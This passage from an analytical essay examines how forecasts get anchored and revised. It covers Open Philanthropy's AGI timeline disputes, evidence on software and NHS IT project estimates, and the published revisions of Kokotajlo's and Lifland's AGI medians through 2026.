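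It also gives little information about other kinds of grant. Anyone trying to persuade governments or the public would need to decide whether to tell them AGI was 30 years away or 10. The same researcher said he did not know how willing the foundation was to fund such work, and he recalled few such projects that were ready for funding in 2020.

Yudkowsky's critics also considered whether grantees had changed their opinions to please Open Philanthropy. The researcher recalled his frustration when someone there would not give their view on a question because they did not want grantees to conform. He accepted that some communities deferred heavily to the foundation anyway, but thought its reputation for careful thinking mattered more than its money.

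Staff who keep quiet about their own views may protect grantees from pressure, but they leave outsiders with only the published reports. Someone who read Cotra's report in 2020 would not have known how many of her colleagues disagreed, or in which direction. Another reply described a private talk in 2018 at which two people close to the foundation said they took short timelines seriously. They insisted on confidentiality because they feared that others would conclude AI was important and join in without worrying about the danger. People around the foundation may have made a 30-year median look more widely shared than it was by keeping shorter estimates private, as researchers in Greenberg's study did by leaving out contrary results, though the people around the foundation thought their reasons were responsible.

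Yudkowsky remembers leaders who expected AGI later than Cotra did, but one person who replied thought that people around the foundation generally expected it sooner. His charge looks weaker against Oxford. According to a participant in a 2017 exercise at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, eight people there each gave a median date without seeing the others' answers. The dates ranged from 2024 to 2079, with a median of 2034.

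The most concrete reply concerns Davidson's model, which appeared two months after ChatGPT and so might look as if Open Philanthropy had held it back until short timelines became respectable. Someone who had helped to build the model answered that its basic argument existed in a spreadsheet by December 2021, and that the report was essentially finished well before ChatGPT. Davidson had spent the year in between adding features, checking the results and responding to reviewers.

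This is good evidence against deliberate suppression. It also suggests that an old estimate can persist without any bias. For about a year, an argument for earlier dates existed inside the foundation while the public could see only the older argument. An organisation that publishes only after expert review will tend to keep an old figure in circulation longer than a blogger would, and more careful review makes the delay longer.

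### How far to trust the only estimate available

In the replies, the researcher who defended Cotra's approach called its central argument "kind of crazy" in absolute terms, though better than every other method he knew. Another participant asked whether a bad argument should move anyone much just because it is the best available, a question any funder faces. People could make a weak argument for 2050 whatever the true date was, so the existence of one is little evidence for 2050.

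The disagreement is really about how large the argument's error is likely to be. Suppose a funder begins with a vague guess whose typical error (one standard deviation) is 30 years, and then sees a model with a typical error of 20 years. If the errors are independent, the best combination weights each figure by one over the square of its error, so the model should get

(1/20²) / (1/20² + 1/30²) ≈ 69%

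of the weight. A model with a typical error of 100 years would get only 8%.

The first decent model should therefore change a funder's estimate a lot. If a second model is independent and equally good, the funder should give each model 41% of the weight and the original guess 18%, regardless of which model came first. If the funder's plans still follow the first model more closely than the second, the first has become an institutional anchor.

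By that standard, Open Philanthropy's publications look fairly good. Davidson's 2021 model of repeated attempts at AGI gave later dates than Cotra's, according to the researcher's reply, and his 2023 model gave earlier ones. Cotra changed her median in between. The foundation had different people produce successive estimates, much like the separation of decisions that Dunegan and colleagues tested. But the models were far from independent. Davidson built his 2023 model on Cotra's framework. He re-examined its structure but, by Alexander's account, kept its weakest number, her low figure for algorithmic progress, until Crox replaced it.

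The same researcher thought Cotra's dates had been too late mainly because she left out the effect of AI on AI research. Alexander's figures suggest this was not the main reason up to 2025, when the effect was small and algorithmic progress was already far faster than Cotra had assumed. The effect may matter more from now on, given METR's estimate of how much AI has recently sped up Anthropic's progress.

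### What the public evidence can settle

Both sides agree that an outsider could fairly have described Open Philanthropy's view in 2020 as a median about 30 years away. The dates of the later work show that its researchers soon revisited that figure. The claim that the figure determined funding is much harder to check.

Yudkowsky's memory of what staff told him is the only public evidence that directly ties the figure to a funding decision. As an applicant, he had a stake in the answer, and he described himself as an outsider to the foundation. Several of the people who contradicted him had worked with the foundation or received its money, and they also relied mostly on memory. Both accounts could be accurate if one staff member told MIRI what to expect and another refused to discuss timelines with a grantee.

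Spending totals would not resolve it either. If the 30-year median had been holding budgets down, grants should have risen after Cotra moved her median to 2040 in 2022. But ChatGPT came out later that year and changed how many people wanted to work on AI safety and how seriously governments took it, among other things. Any of these changes could have raised spending.

The best evidence would be the reasons that staff recorded when they approved or rejected applications between 2020 and 2022. If staff rejected several projects because they made sense only if AGI came within 15 years, Yudkowsky would have a strong case. If staff hardly mentioned dates, or approved projects because they would help in an early scenario, the replies would look right. Greenberg could request grant proposals from the US National Institutes of Health because it is a public agency. Outsiders have no such right to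 a private foundation's files, so Open Philanthropy's successor would have to choose to release them.

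## What happens to first estimates in large IT projects

Outsiders cannot see the files that would show whether Open Philanthropy's funding followed a forecast date for AI's arrival, but large IT projects leave a fuller record. Somebody writes down an estimate before the work starts, managers revise it along the way, and at the end it can be compared with the actual cost and finishing date. For public projects, auditors publish the figures.

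### Do estimates converge?

Software managers commonly expect their estimates to improve as a project proceeds. They picture this as a "cone of uncertainty", which is wide when the project is only an idea and narrows to a point at delivery. The software engineer Barry Boehm drew it in 1981, and Steve McConnell made it popular in a 1996 book. In Boehm's version an early estimate can be wrong by a factor of four either way, so a project that takes one year might first be estimated at anything from three months to four years.

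Little (2006), in *Schedule estimation and uncertainty surrounding the cone of uncertainty*, studied projects at Landmark Graphics, the Houston company where he worked. He found that the range of uncertainty was "nearly identical throughout the project". The errors were also lopsided, with a long tail of very late projects. *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2022), which reviews earlier research, reports that his 106 projects took on average twice as long as originally estimated.

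Plots of such data can still look like a cone, for a reason that Shape of Code's *Multiple estimates for the same project* (2021) explains using 882 estimates from 121 Landmark projects. Suppose a project will take *A* months in total and is a fraction *p* complete, so that the team has already worked *pA* months. Nobody can sensibly estimate a total *E* that is smaller than the time already spent. Therefore *E* ≥ *pA*, and

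*A* / *E* ≤ 1 / *p*.

Halfway through a project, the total time cannot be more than twice the current estimate, however bad the manager's judgement, because the estimate includes the time already spent. Suppose a project will take 20 months and its manager always guesses half the time really left. The first estimate is 10 months, and the estimate at month 10 is 15 months.

| Months worked | Her estimate of the total | Actual total ÷ estimate | Highest ratio possible |
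|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 2.00 | no limit |
| 10 | 15 | 1.33 | 2.00 |
| 15 | 17.5 | 1.14 | 1.33 |
| 18 | 19 | 1.05 | 1.11 |

The project manager's estimates of the total converge, although she is as bad at judging the remaining work in month 18 as she was at the start. AI timelines can narrow in the same way, because each year that ends without AGI rules out some early dates for everyone, whether or not anyone has become better at judging how much work is left.

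The cone itself began as a guess, but later accounts dropped that caveat. *The Cone of Uncertainty*, a chapter in a book on software folklore, traces it to a footnote in which Boehm said the ranges "have been determined subjectively". In 1990 another researcher cited the same part of Boehm's book but described the result as empirically validated, and McConnell then cited that researcher. McConnell's company, Construx, still presents the cone in its own *The Cone of Uncertainty* as showing the degree of error "found in estimates created by skilled estimators".

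After Little published his data, McConnell argued that the cone represents a best case, and that badly run projects stay in a wider "cloud" until the end. Little's data came from one company, so they can't rule this out. But if most projects fall short of the best case, the cone gives a manager no reason to trust her estimate more in month 15 than in month 1.

### Anchors in project estimates

Developers often hear when a customer or chief executive hopes a project will be finished before they give their own estimate. *Anchoring in Project Duration Estimation* (Lorko, Servátka and Zhang, 2019) reviews experiments on how such expectations affect estimates. Jørgensen and Sjøberg found in the laboratory that customers' expectations pulled developers' estimates towards them, and Aranda and Easterbrook (2005) found the same for managers' expectations. A label can also work as an anchor. Jørgensen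 and Grimstad got different estimates of the hours a task would take when they called it a "minor extension", an "extension" or "new functionality".

Jørgensen and Grimstad (2011) then tested anchors in the field, on outsourcing companies estimating software work. The anchors still had a relatively small effect. In a draft of their paper, Lorko, Servátka and Zhang (2018) suggest that the companies took more care because accurate estimates might win them further work. Experience may also have helped, since in another study the anchor influenced people with longer careers less, though it still affected the most experienced.

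Participants in those studies gave one estimate. Lorko and colleagues tested whether an anchor still affects estimates when people estimate the same task again after doing it. In each of three rounds, 93 people judged comparisons between two-digit numbers until each person had 400 right. Before the first round only, the researchers asked one group whether the task would take more or less than 3 minutes, and another whether it would take more or less than 20 minutes. They asked a third group neither question. The researchers paid people for accurate estimates and fast work, hid every clock and never told anyone how long they had taken.

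| Median, in seconds | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate, asked about 3 minutes | 330 | 345 | 420 |
| Estimate, no anchor | 480 | 600 | 550 |
| Estimate, asked about 20 minutes | 890 | 870 | 780 |
| Actual time, range of the three groups | 683–728 | 583–646 | 571–617 |

The gap between the two anchored groups was 560 seconds in the first round and 360 in the third, so 64% of it survived two further estimates. The index from the wheel-of-fortune experiment was 36%. If each new estimate had carried over only that share of the gap, about 70 seconds would have been left. The low anchor wore off faster. By the third round, the low-anchor group no longer differed significantly from the people who had seen no anchor, while the high-anchor group still did.

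Doing the task did not correct people's estimates because they misremembered how long it had taken. After the last round, the typical person in the low group thought it had lasted 360 seconds, and in the high group 735, although both had worked for about ten minutes. One participant estimated 150 seconds, then 180, then 180 again, and took about 600 each time.

The researchers also report that people anchored on their own first estimates. They split the group that had seen no anchor at the median of its first estimates. The lower half started at 330 seconds and ended at 420, while the upper half started at 800 and ended at 710, though both halves took about equally long to do the task. This evidence is weaker than the rest because the researchers did not assign the first estimates at random. Someone with a poor sense of time might give a low figure in every round without being influenced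 by her first one. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter would have to ask only some people for a first estimate.

Lorko and colleagues left out feedback because they expected feedback to make the effect disappear, a guess they say still needs testing. If they are right, their result applies mainly to AI forecasts that get no feedback, such as forecasts of when AGI will arrive.

### How often projects overrun

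The most quoted figures on software projects come from the Standish Group, whose 1994 "Chaos" report classed only 16% of projects as successful. Eveleens and Verhoef challenged this in *The Rise and Fall of the Chaos Report Figures* (2010). Standish counted a project as successful only if it met its estimates of cost, time and functionality, so the figure measures forecasting, not whether the software was useful. The definition also penalizes only optimistic estimates. A manager who doubles every cost and time estimate will nearly always succeed by it, although her forecasts are poor, and a company that rewards this kind of success will get inflated estimates.

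The 16% is less shocking than it looks. A manager whose three estimates were unbiased, with independent errors, would meet all of them only 0.5³ = 12.5% of the time. In practice the errors are related, since late projects usually cost more, so unbiased estimates should produce a somewhat higher rate. Eveleens and Verhoef applied the Standish definitions to 5,457 forecasts of 1,211 real projects and found that the results did not reflect what had happened in those projects. Their main criticism is that Standish averaged figures from organisations whose estimates were biased in unknown and different ways.

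Flyvbjerg and colleagues collected data on a much larger set of 5,392 IT projects that finished between 2002 and 2014. For the 4,677 with usable figures, they divided the actual cost by the estimate. The median ratio was 1.0, and overruns were about as common as underruns. The mean was 1.8 because a few projects cost many times their estimates. One job budgeted at $1,500 cost $425,000.

Two of the same researchers had earlier found this pattern in 1,471 projects, whose average cost overrun was 27%. One in six overran by an average of 200%. The rest must have come in about 8% under budget on average, so hardly any projects had an overrun close to 27%.

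The true record is probably worse. Only 29 of the 367 firms that Flyvbjerg and colleagues approached supplied data, and firms that track their costs carefully may also control them better. The sample leaves out cancelled projects too. Over the 13 years it covers, overruns showed no statistically significant decline, so organisations do not seem to have learned from them.

The estimates came out of negotiations and usually described the "most likely" case. When costs have a long upper tail, the most likely figure is below the median, just as Kokotajlo's modal year came before his median date, so projects should exceed an honest estimate of it more than half the time. These projects exceeded their estimates only about half the time. Managers may have steered towards their budgets, trimming features when money was short and spending any surplus.

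Above twice the estimate, the costs follow a power law, in which very large overruns are far more common than a bell curve would allow. Among projects that reach double their budget, the share that go on to cost more than *x* times the estimate is

(*x* / 2)^(−1.3).

Setting this to one half gives *x* ≈ 3.4. An unbiased manager whose project has just spent twice its budget, and who knows nothing else about it, should forecast a median final cost of 3.4 times the estimate. If the project reaches 3.4 and still isn't finished, the same calculation gives 5.8. Her forecasts keep rising although she has made no mistake, much as a forecaster who gives AGI a constant yearly chance must keep moving her median date later. Half of the projects that reach double their budget stop before 3.4, so for those the forecast is too high.

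Flyvbjerg and colleagues think the tail comes from connections between the parts of a system. A fault in one component forces changes in the components that depend on it, and those changes cause further faults. They reproduced a similar tail in a computer simulation, which shows that this mechanism could produce such a tail but not that it caused the overruns in their data.

### The NHS National Programme for IT

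The programme to computerise England's National Health Service began with a seminar chaired by the Prime Minister, Tony Blair, at 10 Downing Street in February 2002. Sir John Pattison, research director at the Department of Health, later told the BBC that he and his colleagues had ten minutes to make their case, according to Computer Weekly's *NPfIT went ahead after prime minister had 10-minute briefing*. They proposed a national network, electronic patient records, and electronic booking and prescribing.

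The next question was how long it would take. "We swallowed hard and said 'three years'", Pattison told a conference the following month, according to Digital Health's *DH presents blueprint for IT transformation* (2002). Others at the meeting wanted it sooner, and they agreed on two years and nine months. Work was to start in April 2003, so the government expected to finish by the end of 2005. Policy documents promised a nearly paperless health service by then, according to Greenhalgh and Keen's *England's national programme for IT* (2013).

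Pattison's account mentions no plan behind either figure, and outsiders could not easily find out whether one existed. When someone asked the Cabinet Office for its information on the meeting, it at first released only background briefing. The Information Commissioner, who enforces the freedom of information law, eventually decided that the public interest favoured releasing more (ICO, *Cabinet Office*, 2007).

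The first cost estimate was £2.3 billion over three years, according to IT Pro's *National Audit Office claims NPfIT ‘falling far below expectations’*. Most of the later figures come from three reports by the National Audit Office, which checks government spending for Parliament. Its totals for 2006, 2008 and 2011 are in 2004–05 prices.

| When | Cost | Expected completion |
|---|---|---|
| First plan, 2002 | £2.3 billion over three years | End of 2005 |
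| Contracts of 2003–04 | £6.2 billion, main contracts only | 2010 |
| June 2006 | £12.4 billion, all costs to 2013–14 | 2010 |
| May 2008 | £12.7 billion | 2014–15 |
| May 2011 | £11.4 billion, for fewer systems | 2015–16, which the auditors thought unlikely |
| After the programme ended | £9.8 billion over the life of the systems | |

The estimated cost of the NHS's National Programme for IT doubled in 2006, mostly because the new figure covered more. The National Audit Office, in *The National Programme for IT in the NHS* (2006), added about £3.4 billion that local hospitals and other NHS bodies would spend, £1.9 billion of central costs and £0.3 billion to replace contracts that would expire. Additions to the programme itself came to only about £0.6 billion. The auditors warned that the total was "not a budget". Digital Health's *NAO gives positive account of NHS CfH* (2006) noted that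 a figure of £20 billion had also been circulating.

The completion date is better evidence of an estimate that did not change. By June 2006 the pilot of the national patient record had slipped from December 2004 to late 2006, and the programme had spent £654 million on its main contracts, against a planned £1,448 million. Yet the plan was still to finish everything by 2010, which left about four years for work the original schedule had spread over six.

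Two years later, *The National Programme for IT in the NHS* (2008) moved the completion date to 2014–15 in one step, which the auditors described as some four years later than planned. They were counting from 2010, which they called the original aim. Counted from the end of 2005, the date Pattison had announced, the delay was about nine years. The two dates did not refer to quite the same thing, because a UK Parliament briefing described the care records as arriving in three phases up to 2010, but counting from 2010 left the first five years of delay out of the official figure.

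By the third report, the programme's scope had shrunk but its cost had hardly changed. *The National Programme for IT in the NHS* (2011) reports that the Department of Health had given up on an electronic record for every patient. In London it had dropped systems for all 1,243 general practices and about half of the acute hospital trusts, but this saved only £73 million out of £1,021 million. In the North, Midlands and East, 10 of 97 acute trusts and none of the 35 mental health trusts had their systems.

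Some parts of the programme had gone well. By January 2007 the national network connected 18,000 sites, two months ahead of target, and all acute hospitals had digital X-ray systems by 2008. These were more familiar kinds of work than the care records, which needed software that did not exist yet and staff in hundreds of separate organisations who were willing to use it.

The coalition government dismantled the programme in 2011, nearly ten years after the seminar, though many of its systems stayed in use. The National Audit Office's *Review of the final benefits statement* gives the Department's last forecast as £10.7 billion in benefits and £9.8 billion in costs. The auditors thought it very uncertain whether the programme would deliver all those benefits.

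### Why the dates kept moving

Estimate drift is a series of official revisions in the same direction. Forecasters who react too slowly to bad news produce it, and Nordhaus's test is designed to detect it. The programme's completion date moved later by about five years, then four, then one. An unbiased forecaster would make three revisions in the same direction one time in four, so this run is weak evidence of a slow reaction. The 2010 date in the 2006 report is stronger evidence, because the auditors printed the missed milestones beside it.

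Optimism could also explain the drift. Planners tend to picture a project going well, and if they do this each time they re-plan the remaining work, the date slips each time. But officials who swallowed hard before saying three years probably did not expect the work to take less time. They seem to have agreed to a date their superiors wanted. Shape of Code points out that managers have a reason to delay a new estimate for as long as they can, since news of a slipping schedule makes them look bad.

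Suppliers may have bid too low. In 2006 the auditors praised the competition for the contracts, in which the winning suppliers cut their initial bids by £6.8 billion, more than the main contracts were finally worth. Some of that cut was presumably padding in the initial bids, but Accenture, one of the four main suppliers, later set aside $450 million for expected losses and handed its contracts to a competitor. Winning bids can be too low even if the bidders are honest. If two suppliers each bid an unbiased estimate of the cost, with a typical error of 20%, the lower bid will on average be 11% below the true cost.

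Added scope explains part of the rise in cost. By 2008 the main contracts had grown by £678 million, or 11%, mostly because the Department had bought extra functions. But additions are often hard to tell from corrections. Fujitsu, the supplier for the South, asked for more money to meet what it called new requirements. The Department replied that most of them were repairs needed to make Fujitsu's system fit for purpose. They could not agree, and the Department ended the contract in 2008. If the two parties to a contract cannot agree on whether its scope changed, an outsider is unlikely to be able to tell from a series of cost estimates.

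Private forecasts from the time would help separate these causes. If officials privately expected 2012 while publishing 2010, the published date was a political commitment. If they still privately expected 2010 after two years of missed milestones, they were under-reacting. AI forecasters sometimes allow this comparison by disclosing their own estimates, as Kokotajlo did with his median.

### What carries over to AI forecasts

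Several of these problems can arise without a contract or budget. People who re-estimate without feedback can stay close to their first number, whether they are predicting how long a simple task will take or when AGI will arrive. A new baseline can also hide earlier revisions, as the 2010 baseline did for the NHS programme.

Other features of IT projects have no close counterpart in AI forecasting. Project managers can make an estimate come true by cutting features or adding staff, while most people who publish AI timelines have no control over when AGI arrives. AI companies have some, since they decide how much to spend. A contract also makes an estimate expensive to change, because the customer may owe compensation, as the Department did when hospitals declined the new systems. Forecasters can revise an AGI date without owing anyone compensation.

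The largest difference between IT projects and AGI forecasts is that a project ends. An auditor can compare the 2002 estimate with what happened by 2011. Researchers can do this for thousands of projects, so they know that the median error is near zero but some errors are very large. Nobody has such a record for AGI. The direction of the error also differs. The famous IT failures finished later than planned, but in Todd's comparison most AI forecasters had expected slower progress than occurred, so delays in government computer systems are not a good reason to add ten years to an AGI date.

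### Reference-class forecasting

The main remedy for bad project estimates is reference-class forecasting. The estimator collects finished projects of the same kind, records how far each one's final cost was from its estimate, and assumes that her project's error comes from the same distribution, whereas normally she would add up the costs of the tasks in the plan. Kahneman and Tversky suggested using past outcomes this way in 1979.

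In the sample that Flyvbjerg and colleagues compiled, the median ratio of actual to estimated cost was 1.0, so a manager who accepts an even chance of overrunning can keep her estimate. But 495 projects, or about 11%, cost more than double their estimates. If she wants a lower risk of overrunning, she can use that share and the power law to calculate the budget she needs.

| Accepted chance of an overrun | Budget, as a multiple of the estimate |
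|---|---|
| 50% | 1.0 |
| 11% | 2.0 |
| 5% | 3.6 |
| 1% | 12 |

Few organisations would approve a project at twelve times its estimated cost. A manager can learn from past projects that a disaster is possible, but she can't simply budget for one when overruns can be this large. She would do better to split the project up, so that a fault in one part cannot spread to the rest, or to decide in advance when to stop it.

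Lorko and colleagues tested a very simple version, using the average time everyone had needed in one round as the forecast for each person in the next. It beat people's own estimates 69% of the time.

| Average error, in seconds | People's own estimates | Average of the previous round |
|---|---|---|
| Round 2 | 251 | 162 |
| Round 3 | 227 | 128 |

People got faster with practice, so the average from round 1 was about 100 seconds too long for round 2. It was still more accurate than individual guesses because those varied so widely. The advantage was smaller among people who had seen no anchor, and by round 3 it was no longer statistically significant for them.

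The experiment suited the method almost ideally, because the earlier cases were the same task, which the same people had just done. No two IT programmes are that similar, and a manager who wants a low figure can choose a class of cheap projects. The NHS programme would have been especially hard to match with earlier projects, as the auditors thought it wider and more complex than any other healthcare IT programme in the world. A cautious official could still have asked how long smaller hospital systems had taken and treated the answer as a minimum.

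For AGI the choice of reference class matters even more, because there are no finished cases. A forecaster could use past attempts at ambitious technologies, as Davidson did in his 2021 model, or the record of earlier AI predictions, and get dates decades apart. She could instead use her own short-range forecasts, which can already be checked against results. For example, measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 75% of the pace forecast in *AI 2027*. Applying that ratio to an event forecast to be 24 months away would have put it 32 months away. But progress then sped up and the forecasters moved their dates earlier, so a correction based on one year's errors would have moved their dates in the wrong direction.

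## How forecasters who publish their revisions have moved

Well-known people in AI seldom give precise dates for AGI and seldom update the ones they give, according to *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026), a comparison of published timelines by FutureSearch, a company that sells AI forecasting tools. Among the few who do revise, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland have the fullest records. AI Futures Project lists Kokotajlo's medians since 2018 and Lifland's since 2021, with reasons for many of the changes.

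### Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians

| When Kokotajlo gave it | Median | Years ahead | What the date referred to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 (inferred) | 52 | Machines matching human intelligence |
| Early 2020 | 2050 (inferred) | 30 | The same |
| November 2020 | 2030 | 10 | The "point of no return" |
| August 2021 to early 2022 | 2029 | 8 | AGI |
| December 2022 to January 2025 | 2027 | 5, falling to 2½ | AGI, or automation of 99% of remote jobs |
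| February to April 2025 | 2028 | 3 | AGI, or an "intelligence explosion" |
| August 2025 | End of 2029 | 4 | AGI |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 5 | AGI |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | 5 | AGI |

Kokotajlo's date moved 43 years earlier in under five years, stayed at 2027 for just over two years, and then moved later four times in twelve months. Part of the largest change, from 2050 to 2030, may come from a new definition. The 2030 date was for the point of no return, after which people can no longer change how things turn out, and that could come before AGI. But the new definition can't explain most of the change, because Kokotajlo's next date, 2029, was for AGI itself.

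| When Lifland gave it | Median | Revision in years | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2060 | | Close to Holden Karnofsky's published view |
| July 2022 | 2050 | −10 | AI beat his forecasts on two benchmarks |
| January 2024 | 2038 | −12 | Forgotten; probably GPT-4 and Ajeya Cotra's earlier date |
| Mid-2024 | 2035 | −3 | Partly, time spent with people who expected AGI soon |
| December 2024 | 2032 | −3 | Early results from his model; a research benchmark |
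| April 2025 | 2031 | −1 | The finished model |
| July 2025 | 2033 | +2 | Corrections to the model; signs that AI had slowed programmers down |
| November 2025 | 2035 | +2 | Early results from a new model |
| January 2026 | January 2035 | about 0 | |

Lifland's record is long enough to try Nordhaus's test. Without the last row, his record has seven revisions, or six successive pairs. In five of the pairs, both revisions go the same way. If each revision were equally likely to go either way, five or more matches out of six would happen 11% of the time. Fitting Nordhaus's line gives a λ of about 0.7, with a standard error of about 0.3. Both results suggest under-reaction, but neither is strong enough to rule out chance.

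The results also depend on small choices about which revisions to count. AI Futures Project treats a bare year as the middle of that year, so the move from "2035" to "January 2035" counts as half a year earlier. Including that move gives five matches out of seven, and chance alone would produce at least that many 23% of the time. The 2060 and 2050 dates were for "transformative AI", a different event from AGI as the project now defines it. Excluding them leaves three matches out of four, and chance alone would produce at least that many 31% of the time.

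### Late news or new news

The reasons Lifland gave are more informative than the test. Several of his revisions followed evidence that did not exist when he made the previous forecast, such as new benchmark scores, so they may reflect a run of good results rather than under-reaction. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) supports this explanation. It fitted steady and accelerating curves to four measures of AI ability, checked which curves best predicted held-back data, and found strong evidence of acceleration in three. Anyone extrapolating a steady trend would have been surprised repeatedly.

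Other reasons for revising seem to involve information that the forecaster could have used sooner. Lifland thinks that his January 2024 revision came partly from "further digesting" Cotra's 2022 change of mind. In mid-2024 he also seems to have been influenced by the opinions of people he spent time with, which were probably known before then. He might have been right to wait, since another person's date is weaker evidence than a benchmark score and may deserve weight only once the argument behind it has been examined.

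Lifland's two later revisions in 2025 fit neither story neatly. A forecaster who is slowly catching up should get closer to the truth with each revision. But if AGI arrives in the next few years, these revisions, which he based on a corrected model and a discouraging result about programmers, moved his forecast further from the truth. Although both went in the same direction, his mistake would then be giving the latest evidence too much weight, rather than catching up too slowly.

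Influence from other forecasters is another reason Kokotajlo's revisions match theirs. He moved to 2028 in February 2025 mainly because an argument by Lifland and their colleague Nikola Jurkovic had convinced him. His August 2025 date followed a conversation with Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher. The records of forecasters who persuade each other can't count as independent tests.

### Earlier again in 2026

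In 2026 both men moved back towards earlier dates. Most of their published figures that year are for an "Automated Coder", an AI that a leading company would keep even if that meant losing all its human software engineers.

| When they gave it | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

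AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains the April change. New models had kept METR's time horizon growing quickly, and Kokotajlo cut his estimate of its doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He had also thought that an Automated Coder would need to complete tasks that take a skilled person three years, at an 80% success rate. He reduced this to one year because a new Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.6, had impressed him. That requires log₂ 3 ≈ 1.6 fewer doublings, so at four months each, this change alone brought the date about six months closer. The project's medians for AGI, which it now defines as AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, also moved about a year and a half earlier.

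Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026) that their timelines "haven't changed much", although the medians of two of them had moved by roughly half a year. Until then, they had not settled whether their dates allowed for governments or companies slowing AI down. From August the dates assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, which makes them a little earlier than unconditional dates would be. Some of the August change may therefore come from this new assumption.

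The August forecast added a method based on coding "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo put it at 2 and thought an Automated Coder would correspond to about 20. In the simplest version, the quantity (uplift − 1) doubles at a steady rate, so it has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes

log₂ 19 ≈ 4.25 doublings.

At his five months per doubling, that takes 21 months and ends in May 2028. Surveys of Anthropic's staff implied about 3.5 months per doubling, which would have given November 2027. Kokotajlo thought the staff probably overestimated their own speed-up. He also chose five months partly in deference to Lifland and Greenblatt, who thought the doubling was slower, and this made his forecast up to half a year later.

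Kokotajlo was struck that three methods, based on time horizons, uplift and revenue, gave nearly the same date, and this made him more confident. But he had chosen the inputs to all three, so their agreement is less reassuring than it sounds. A footnote to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* acknowledges that the forecasters may have been "subconsciously biased" towards their existing views, although they tried not to look at the results while choosing the inputs.

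### The November forecast

Less than three months later they changed their dates sharply. METR had spent about 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports METR's finding that Anthropic's models had been gaining about 29 points a year on a combined benchmark since October 2025, up from about 15 before. That is 1.9 times as fast, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the speed-up, which would mean AI was multiplying the pace by about 1.7.

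Kokotajlo's August forecast implied less than a 4% chance of a figure that high by November, and he expected progress to speed up more than his co-authors expected. He also gave a superhuman AI researcher a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. On 10 November, Lifland and colleagues wrote that one would likely arrive in 2027.

A change that large can be reasonable. Suppose that in August someone had 90% confidence in the model and kept 10% for the possibility that it badly underrated AI's contribution to research, in which case a 1.7-fold speed-up by November had an even chance. If METR's figure is right, the second possibility now has a probability of

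(0.1 × 0.5) / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.04) ≈ 58%.

A single surprising measurement would have turned a minor doubt into the leading view. The forecasters thought the matter urgent and published quickly, with little time to work out why their model had failed. They tried several simple extrapolations and also the old model, keeping only those of its simulated futures that matched METR's estimate. The filtered model gave February 2027. Most of the extrapolations gave dates between July and December 2027, and one gave mid-2028.

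The weak point is METR's figure, which outsiders cannot fully check. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential material, and it redacted most of the evidence that METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) describes as most informative. The measured speed-up also concerns "well specified tasks" (Chan and Huamani, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Associated Press, 2026), whereas much research is not well specified.

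Tadepalli at first endorsed METR's findings, then decided that people were revising their views too quickly. He argues that METR ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training but not in the computing power used for experiments. He also argues that a company whose researchers become more productive would naturally give them more computing power for experiments. In one published model, doubling the growth rate of experimental computing power would speed up progress 1.24-fold without any extra help from AI.

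He also doubts how much AI helps each researcher. Staff at Anthropic said in informal polls that AI made them up to 12 times as fast. Tadepalli calculated that even with a sevenfold speed-up, the company would be better off firing 98% of its researchers than giving up its best models. When OpenAI asked its own researchers what they would give up to keep the latest models, their answers implied a speed-up of only about 1.3 times. He suspects that the poll's format affects the answers, since few people who say "12 times" would say that they had become 1,100% more productive. In the same model, a speed-up near 1.3 means that AI's help raises the pace of progress by only 10–12%.

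If the two effects multiply, the result is about 1.4 (1.24 × 1.12). This is below METR's central estimate of 1.9, but METR said it would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3. Tadepalli's objection is therefore consistent with a real acceleration in which AI plays a much smaller part. In that case, the November forecast is too early.

The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, makes the opposite complaint, that many people were "fixing their failure to update previously", since Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing their faster pace for months. The AI Futures Project's record gives him some support. In April the project had noted that company researchers it respected were predicting automated AI research even sooner than it did, and it gave those predictions little weight. However, company staff have reasons to exaggerate, and METR takes no payment for its evaluations,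 so waiting for an outside measurement was defensible. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

### Anchor or vindication

Kokotajlo is again forecasting 2027, though for a narrower event than the AGI he once expected by then. There is some reason to suspect that his old scenario influenced this. In August he used *AI 2027* as one of his forecasting methods, measuring how fast the world was moving through the scenario's events and extrapolating. Progress at 75% of the scenario's pace implied an Automated Coder in mid-2027, and he moved his median a month earlier to reflect this.

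But measuring progress against an earlier forecast doesn't necessarily anchor the new one, because the date this method gives depends on the pace the forecasters measure. When they measured a pace of 65% in early 2026, the method gave 2028. Kokotajlo had also spent most of 2025 moving away from 2027, which an anchored forecaster would have been reluctant to do.

Lifland is the better test because he could not have been returning to an old number of his own. He never had a median for AGI earlier than 2031, and in August he did not expect even an Automated Coder until 2030, yet he joined the November forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. He had, however, helped to write the scenario, and he works closely with Kokotajlo. Forecasters outside the project also moved, and Mowshowitz reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. All of them were reacting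 to the same METR report, so if METR is wrong, all their forecasts will be wrong too.

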